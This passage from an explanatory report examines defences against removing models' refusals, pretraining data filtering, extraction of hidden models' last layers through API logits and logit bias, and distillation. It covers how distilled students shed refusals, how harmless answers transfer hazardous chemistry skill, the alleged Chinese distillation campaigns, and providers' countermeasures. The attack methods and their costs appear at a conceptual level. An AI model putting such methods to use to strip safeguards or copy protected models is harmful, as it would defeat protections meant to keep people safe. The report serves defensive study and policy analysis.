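| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

INSEP had the highest average score on every model. It also came first on every model except Mistral 7B when only the most damaging attack on each model counted. Measuring harm alone isn't enough, because AMRA had slightly lower harm than INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B but nearly half its answers didn't address the question. Every defence except INSEP scored worse than no defence on at least one model.

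INSEP's lead is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because the researchers ran the other methods with their published settings. When they searched for better settings, one of the general safety methods improved from 0.46 to 0.76 on Qwen2.5-7B. They were also testing their own defence, and the attacks estimated a direction from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. But they also tested an attacker with entirely different requests, and report that INSEP still held.

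The comparison leaves out fine-tuning. This is a serious omission because ART failed against that attack, which shows that a model can resist the removal of its refusal direction and still be no harder to fine-tune. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a new direction on the defended model. The comparison doesn't include TAR, SEAM or decoy directions, so there is no direct evidence of how INSEP ranks against them.

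AMRA, decoy directions and INSEP share another untested weakness. Every weight edit their designers tried begins by estimating one or more directions. Weidmann's optimisation-based edit doesn't need such an estimate, and in Young's tests it succeeded on Gemma 4 31B where plain removal of a direction had failed. An attacker with such a method might be able to ignore a false or blurred direction.

### Never teaching the knowledge

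Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is meant to leave a model with little dangerous knowledge even if someone removes its refusals. It doesn't protect the refusals themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out specialised biology that is fairly harmless but stands in for knowledge about biological threats. A keyword search flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training set, and the strictest filter removed every flagged document. In the last stage of training, a milder filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

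The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP to measure what the models knew. These questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline.

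The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the defences added to finished models. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. Altering activations directly raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not in the other format, so the researchers suspect that it mainly helped the models guess.

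Many attackers could still do that much training, since the attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien's team argues that getting good training data would be harder, and notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. But Casper and colleagues note that thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars, and consider it unclear whether having to find the data would stop anyone.

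Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the question.

Someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and the same might be true of models. If so, a model trained without data on a subject would be less useful for it, even with a search tool. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

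O'Brien and colleagues caution that their models handle only text, have no chat training, and are weaker than the best models of similar size. They also note that multiple-choice questions can't measure whether a model could help someone carry out a complicated project. The results seem specific to technical knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic or generally harmful text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts. O'Brien's team suspects that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests can develop even after filtering.

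### The weaker result in gpt-oss

The main evidence against relying on filtering comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found the model's filtering ineffective. They give no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the targeted knowledge the model retained or how easily training restored it.

Both results may be right. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also suggest that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic within one, and that its success may depend on details of the method. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

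OpenAI's worst-case tests were also more demanding, because the model could look things up with a web browser. O'Brien's fine-tuning tests mostly measured whether a model could relearn facts. A filter could make facts harder to relearn and still do little to limit a capable model that can look them up.

Cybersecurity may be especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering can limit a model's use for attack without damaging its use for defence.

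## What a hidden model's answers reveal about its parameters

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers doesn't need to make them tamper-resistant, but the model still computes every answer from those weights. If an API returns enough numbers along with the text, a user can calculate some of the weights from them. In 2024, two research teams used this approach to learn the width of commercial language models, and one also recovered the last layer of two older models. Providers have since limited the numbers they return.

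### Why logits reveal the hidden size

A model's logits z come from multiplying its final vector h by a matrix W:

z = Wh

The length of h, called the hidden size, is usually far smaller than the vocabulary. In gpt-oss, for example, 2,880 numbers determine all 201,088 logits, so the logits can't all vary independently.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a + b, a − b).

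| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 7, 2) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10, 5) |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out that the logits for prompt C are twice B's minus A's. The logits for any other prompt are also a combination of A's and B's. However many logit vectors the outsider collects, they span only two dimensions, so the hidden size must be two.

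The number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans is the rank of the matrix made from them. For a model with a hidden size of 2,880, the rank would rise with each new prompt until it reached 2,880 and then stop. Probabilities work almost as well as logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they leave one constant unknown for each prompt. However, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that the same limit on dimensions applies to probabilities.

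Computers round their results, so real logit vectors are never exact combinations of one another. Researchers therefore estimate the hidden size by measuring how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and counting the directions before the variation drops almost to zero. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open-weight models with known hidden sizes. The estimate was within one of the true size for five. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

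### Recovering the last layer

With enough logit vectors, an outsider can also recover W, except for an ambiguity that no amount of data will remove. In the example, we could double every number in the first column of W and halve the first entry of every hidden vector, and the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible square matrix G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so the outsider can find WG but can't tell which G it contains. This is what researchers mean when they say that they recovered a layer "up to symmetry". For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss, W has about 579 million entries and G about 8.3 million, so most of the information in the layer would still be exposed.

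Carlini and colleagues compared their recovered matrices with the real ones, using the G that made each pair match most closely. The typical error on the six open-weight models was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, against 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

An attacker can in principle narrow the ambiguity to a rotation. Most models rescale the final vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all the possible vectors on a sphere. W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape gives further information about W. But this is much more expensive, because the number of outputs required grows with the square of the hidden size. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates the query cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002, a small OpenAI model, and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model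 at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the queries would cost over $16 million, and by a rough extrapolation, calculating the ellipsoid from the outputs would take thousands of years.

### The commercial models

Carlini's team had OpenAI's permission to test five of its models. The table gives the hidden sizes they found and the cost of the queries.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
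|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The paper's text describes recovering the last layer of all five models, but its detailed results give an error only for ada and babbage. According to those results, the team didn't recover the last layer of the other three, to protect the weights. The team deleted the data afterwards.

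Finlayson and colleagues independently had the same idea and applied it to another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they estimated a hidden size between 4,600 and 4,650. But they guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the estimate too high. This guess is much less certain than the measurement. Neither babbage-002 nor gpt-oss has a hidden size that is a power of two, so OpenAI doesn't always follow that convention.

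They also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 are about that large. That figure depends on the guess being right, and the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. We can't work out from the hidden size alone how many layers a model has or how wide their inner parts are.

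### How providers restricted token probabilities

The attacks on commercial models relied on two features that the APIs had at the time. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive.

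Removing logit bias would be the simplest defence, but customers use it to control the format of a model's answers and keep unwanted words out of them. Carlini's team suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that use logit bias and probabilities together, because access to both made the attack ten times cheaper. A provider could also add small random dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 this way.

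Adding noise to the logits protects the weights better than it protects the hidden size. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with a hidden size of 64. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimate of the hidden size was still exactly 64 when the noise was as large as the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits specifically to hide the rank while keeping the model useful.

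Recent papers differ on how much access providers give to token probabilities. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider giving any access, and only for a handful of models. In April 2026, *What do your logits know?* reported that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models show scores for the top 20 tokens. In July 2026, Ellis, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers show only the probability of the token the model chose and no longer allow logit bias. These papers may be describing different models, and providers can change their APIs at any time. None describes a major provider that returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

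These restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check on a provider. The set of logit vectors a model can produce is specific to that model, so customers could use it to detect an unannounced update, or to catch a company selling someone else's open-weight model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that an output from one saved version of a small model didn't fit the versions saved just before and after it. They thought the benefits of this kind of checking outweighed the harm to providers, and saw no need for APIs to change.

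### What the restricted APIs still reveal

Ellis and colleagues tested how much an outsider could learn about a model from the probability of the chosen token and the time the model takes to respond. They estimated the hidden size of 32 open-weight models with an average error of 23%, and got it exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total parameter count were off by about 50% on average.

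This is far less precise than the 2024 results and costs much more. The median attack needed about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. The researchers didn't test production models, whose response times may be harder to interpret, and their method doesn't recover any weights.

Providers could instead list the most likely tokens in order, without any numbers. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a ranking of the whole vocabulary is enough to recover a rough version of the last layer of Pythia 70M, a very small model. Shorter rankings are much safer. When the list had fewer than about 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens, the recovered layer resembled the real one less than a sibling model's last layer did.

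Logit bias can leak weights even when the API returns no probabilities. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the output layer of a small public model, up to symmetry, using only the tokens it chose. Their result supports removing or limiting logit bias as well as hiding probabilities.

A model's text output alone gives some indication of its size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a minimum parameter count from how well a model can continue famous texts, since a model needs enough parameters to memorise them. The estimate reveals nothing about individual weights.

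### The layers below the last one

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights: 579 million in gpt-oss-120b, or about 0.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to the rest of the network, which contains attention and other nonlinear steps.

Khilar argues that part of the difficulty is that many different lower layers produce exactly the same outputs. For example, two added neurons that read the same input and write opposite outputs would cancel out, so no query could reveal them. Weights that respond only to inputs the model never receives can't be recovered from its answers either. In Khilar's toy model, 87.5% of the weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. That share is high because the inputs covered only 8 of 64 dimensions, so we can't infer from it how much of a real language model is unrecoverable.

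Researchers have recovered complete networks of kinds other than language models. Their attacks mostly exploit ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so that the network's behaviour changes abruptly at certain points. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the efficient versions work only on fairly small or simple networks and typically need 64-bit precision. Language models are much larger, take tokens as input instead of freely adjustable numbers, and usually use other activation functions.

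Someone with direct access to a model's inner layers can recover information about their weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied single feed-forward blocks in small image-recognition transformers. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered the directions of its first-layer weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. But they already knew the block's design, and they could send it any vector and read its raw output, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Such access might exist where a company splits a model between several machines and lets outsiders call one part separately.

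None of these results would let anyone remove a hosted model's refusals. Someone who extracts the last layer has a copy of one matrix, and editing that copy does not change the model the provider runs.

### Recovering weights and imitating behaviour

An outsider who can't recover a model's weights may still be able to imitate it by distillation. Two models can agree on almost every input and have completely different weights, so a good imitation doesn't show that anyone has recovered the original's parameters. Recovering the last layer exactly also doesn't let someone imitate the model, because that layer can't answer questions on its own.

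Hasan and Vassilev recovered the directions in a block, kept them fixed in a replacement block, and trained the remaining weights on examples to match the original block's outputs. With the replacement in place, the image classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for a language model's last layer, and left open whether exact extraction is more dangerous than imitation. At present it seems less dangerous, because it recovers so little of the model and providers can make it harder by returning fewer numbers alongside the text. Imitation can work from the text itself, which providers have to return to serve their customers.

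## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, training adjusts the student's weights to lower

loss = −Σ p_teacher × log p_student

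where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the API returns those numbers, a single query supplies all three. If it returns only text, a query supplies one word, and the student trains on it with the ordinary loss, −log p_student(word). If the query is repeated many times, about 60% of the answers will contain the first word, 30% the second and 10% the third, so the average of the ordinary loss approaches the loss in the formula. Distillation therefore needs more queries when a provider stops returning probabilities, but it is still possible.

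Most people now use the word "distillation" more broadly. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) applies the term to training on a stronger model's written answers or on its reasoning traces (the working it writes out before it answers). The term also covers using a strong model to judge a weaker one's answers during reinforcement learning.

Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. Disputes over distillation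 are mostly about permission and scale. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that its terms forbid.

Sokhansanj objects to calling even those campaigns theft of a model, because a distiller never obtains the weights or the source code. Sokhansanj also argues that copyright, patent and trade-secret law all fit distillation badly, since anyone with an account can get the answers. Opening accounts under false identities after a provider has cut off access is legally riskier and may break US computer-fraud law.

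### Whether the teacher's refusals carry over

A student mainly learns how its teacher behaves on the kinds of input the distiller sends. It can't learn a fact from the teacher if none of the teacher's answers use that fact. Likewise, it probably won't learn to refuse from the teacher if none of those answers are refusals.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated that the safeguards "do not transfer", but the company gave no refusal rates to support this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly warns that a student model can gain advanced abilities without inheriting the teacher's safeguards.

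A student model trained on the text of a teacher's answers can't learn safeguards that operate outside the teacher, such as running a classifier or closing an account. But a refusal is an answer like any other, so a student trained on enough of its teacher's refusals should learn to refuse too.

But someone distilling a model for better coding or reasoning has little reason to send harmful requests, and can delete any refusals. Training on the remaining harmless answers can weaken the student's existing refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

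The student's developer can also add its own safety training. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, of distilling American models' cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3. That model evidently had some restrictions, because researchers had to remove them before it complied with every harmful request. Their work doesn't show whether the restrictions came from a teacher or from Zhipu.

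Distillation can also give the student model restrictions that the teacher doesn't have. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

A good way to test whether a student model learns its teacher's refusals would be to train two copies of the student, one on the teacher's answers and one on similar text from elsewhere, and give both the same harmful requests. In July 2026, Sokhansanj was still calling for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

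### Harmful skills from harmless answers

A model's refusals don't necessarily stop other models from learning dangerous skills from its answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless answers from a model with safeguards could make open-weight models better at harmful tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet harmless questions in a field related to hazardous chemistry, trained four open-weight models on the answers, and tested them on eight hazardous chemistry tasks.

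The students were abliterated versions, so the experiment measures whether skill carries over and can't show whether refusals do.

The researchers report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the student's improvement with the distance it had to make up:

PGR = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

The teacher's score here is for a version of Claude that answers the harmful tasks. If the student scores 1 before training and 3 afterwards, and the teacher scores 6, the PGR is (3 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. Training has closed 40% of the initial gap between the student and the teacher, although the student's score is now half the teacher's.

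Of the four students, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most of the gap, an average of 38.8% over the eight tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, recovered the least, at 24.7%. The researchers also trained the same students on their own answers or on chemistry textbooks, with a broadly similar amount of text. Those students improved little or got worse, so Claude's answers evidently contributed something that extra training and textbooks did not. The researchers kept the answers to similar lengths because their judge tended to treat longer ones as more detailed.

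The student's gains depended on the subject of the answers. In a separate comparison, training on harmless answers from the most closely related field recovered 33.7% of the gap, while answers from more distant scientific subjects recovered between 7.4% and 16.9%. Claude's style was much the same across subjects, so the students seem to have learned some chemistry as well as Claude's writing style.

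Anthropic has since claimed a wider effect. In September it wrote that, in its own research, distilled models could help with dangerous biology or cyber tasks even when the exchanges they were trained on contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which a student model could plausibly apply more widely than facts about chemistry. But Anthropic published no measurements with the claim, and the best measurements from Kaunismaa's team show that the gain shrinks quickly as the subject of the training exchanges gets further from the subject of the task.

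Students improved when they were trained on a better teacher's answers. With answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, Llama 3.3 70B reached a PGR of 71.1%. The researchers kept the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the 100% mark, so this figure measures progress towards that model, not towards Claude 4 Opus. Suppose the student starts at 1 and reaches 4.5, while the older Claude scores 6 and the newer one scores 9. The student has then recovered 70% of the gap to the older model (3.5/5), but only 44% of the gap to the newer one (3.5/8). Even so, the same open-weight model became more dangerous when a better hosted model appeared, although its original weights hadn't changed.

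The teacher's safeguards gave some protection, as limiting the student to harmless answers reduced the gain by about a third. Training on harmless questions and answers recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 50.9% for harmful ones. The researchers also tried a version of Claude guarded by strict classifiers, and it refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions. They still collected other harmless answers from it, and Llama 3.3 70B recovered 49.0% of the gap after training on them, compared with 47.2% using a similar teacher without classifiers. To prevent this, a provider would have to refuse many ordinary chemistry questions.

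### What the 40 per cent figure can support

Marking the answers was difficult because one wrong detail can ruin a procedure. The researchers had a language model compare each answer with reference answers, one part of the task at a time. They then asked chemical-weapons experts to compare 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks. The model and the experts preferred the same answer 88% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts 72% of the time, which makes the model's 88% less impressive.

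The researchers also planted mistakes in good answers to test the judge, which lowered its score for 50.9% of the mistakes. An older method, which counts technical keywords, detected only 10.5%. By the keyword method, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap instead of 38.8%, so the measured recovery depends heavily on how the answers are graded.

A PGR of about 40% means that the student's written answers scored closer to Claude's, not that 40% of the procedures would work. A student could improve on most parts of a procedure but still get an essential one wrong, so its score would rise while the answer remained useless. The tasks also cover only one narrow area, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models. The study is good evidence that harmless answers can transfer some hazardous skill, but weaker evidence of how much they would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

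### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

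The September account lists seven companies and gives much larger numbers. The table shows the five companies for which Anthropic provides counts. Each daily average is the count divided by the number of days in the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
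| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic gives no counts for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax appears to have set up a resale service to collect such records.

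The counts are a poor measure of how much training data each company gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work on its own AI research. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from their own models, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says these requests contained live passwords and confidential company documents, and that the customers probably didn't know where their data had gone.

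Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It matched request records and network infrastructure to particular companies, and in some cases to named staff. Other AI companies corroborated some of the February findings. But Anthropic's accounts describe this evidence and don't include the records themselves, so outsiders have to trust much of what it says about companies it competes with.

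The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April warning from Kratsios that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a longer account in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

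China rejects the claims. Its embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which cites Bloomberg. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The embassy's reported replies don't address particular accounts, dates or models.

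### Dates that don't fit

Parts of the agencies' advisory can't be right as written, because the agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 partly on models that came out half a year after it. They date R1 to early 2025, and say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, whose full name in Anthropic's developer documentation ends in 20250805, which points to the same month.

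The agencies may have been counting later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names. The name of R1-0528, which OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, suggests that it dates from 28 May, which would still be too early. Later versions of V3 might fit, but the agencies don't mention any in their account of DeepSeek.

The list also includes older models, such as GPT-4o, that were available early enough to be used in training R1, so R1 could still have learned from American models. The error suggests that the agencies merged evidence about different periods or different student models, which makes the list unreliable for working out which model was trained on which other model's answers.

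The entries for Moonshot raise further doubts. They include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so training on its answers requires no access to OpenAI's servers. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic reported in the same month that Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models. It described only one attempt on Fable in any detail, by Zhipu, and said that Zhipu abandoned it.

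### How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' model development, and say they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much effort a company made to collect answers. How much the answers helped is a different quantity:

contribution = ability of the student with the teacher's answers − ability of the same student without them

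Kaunismaa's team measured something close to this for one narrow skill. Making the comparison for a commercial model would mean training it twice, which would be very expensive, and only its developer could do it.

Sokhansanj argues that too little is known about how much distillation contributes to a model's capabilities. It might substantially improve models near the frontier, or it might mostly help smaller ones. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax in Anthropic's February figures, yet it is among China's strongest developers. The September figures weaken this argument, because Anthropic counted about 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July 2026 as in its whole February account. But those later exchanges can't have contributed to DeepSeek's earlier models.

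Independent tests show how far behind the Chinese models are, but they only slightly narrow the possible explanations. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. A gap of this size could result from distillation, the company's own research, other laboratories' published methods, or a mixture of these.

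Anthropic wrote in February that its Chinese rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It also says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That makes it plausible that distillation contributed substantially to those advances, but Anthropic sells the models its rivals allegedly copied and uses these claims to argue for export controls on chips. Several American companies have reported large-scale attempts at distillation, so it is reasonable to believe they happened. But showing that they were the core of Chinese development would take much better evidence than a count of exchanges.

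### Detecting distillers and hiding the reasoning

A single request from a distiller can look like any other customer's, so providers search for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers to flag likely distillation, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban the accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity.

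Providers especially want to protect reasoning traces, because these contain steps that the final answer leaves out. A student model trained on them can learn how to work towards an answer as well as the answer itself. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, and the full version passes through developers' software only in encrypted form.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check, in which the API returns an error unless encrypted reasoning is sent back with the conversation that produced it. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On several models, an account also cannot use reasoning that an unrelated account produced.

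Because of the check, honest developers' software may now fail if it shortens or rewrites earlier messages to save space. Developers can drop the reasoning instead, but the model may then use many more tokens.

OpenAI tested its own safeguards with automated attackers that adapted to them. On average, the attackers recovered protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against methods that OpenAI didn't think to include.

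### Altering the answers

A provider can also make its model's answers less useful for training a student model. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, which would spoil the training data without alerting the people who collect it.

Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Fable 5, which launched with a safeguard that changed answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations of the model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June and said it would instead visibly send such requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A visible safeguard is fairer to customers flagged by mistake, but easier for distillers to study.

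The agencies made their recommendation three months after that apology. They want companies to inform legitimate researchers, but a provider can't always identify them. TNW points out that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

### Sharing information between providers

When one company improves its defences, distillers can move to another company's models. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities because the safeguards were degrading its results. It says Zhipu switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to a leading model from another American laboratory, whose safeguards Zhipu thought were weaker. Anthropic therefore shares technical information about campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and governments, as the agencies recommend. Sokhansanj, who opposes treating distillation as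 theft, also supports such sharing and suggests an exemption from competition law to make it easier.

### Anthropic's claimed 90 to 99 per cent reduction

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the underlying measure, a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the reasoning tokens distillers extract.

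A 90% reduction leaves ten times as much data as a 99% reduction. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by the same proportions, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. Fifteen million is nearly the total for all three companies in the February account. Anthropic says that distillers can gain a good deal from fewer exchanges than they collected, so even a tenfold reduction might leave enough to be useful.

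Anthropic made the measurement itself and can count only the extraction it knows about. If some distillers have avoided detection, the true reduction is smaller. The figure also concerns reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much the new methods limit training on Claude's visible answers.

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic now controls how reasoning moves between accounts, blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a million legitimate requests would produce up to 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it has turned away significant revenue by refusing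 traffic from extraction attempts.

Hiding the reasoning would not have prevented the copying in Kaunismaa's experiment, because the student models learned from ordinary answers to harmless questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could reserve advanced scientific help for vetted users. They also suggest that developers of open-weight models could measure, before release, how much a model improves when trained on a stronger model's answers, and allow for the even stronger models that will appear later. They don't expect either measure to be a complete solution.

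## Where control ends between API-only and open-weight release

In 2025, OpenAI could undo a flawed GPT-4o update for everyone because every request went through its servers. If the open-weight model gpt-oss turned out to have an equally serious fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but anyone with a copy could keep using the old one, including people who found the fault useful.

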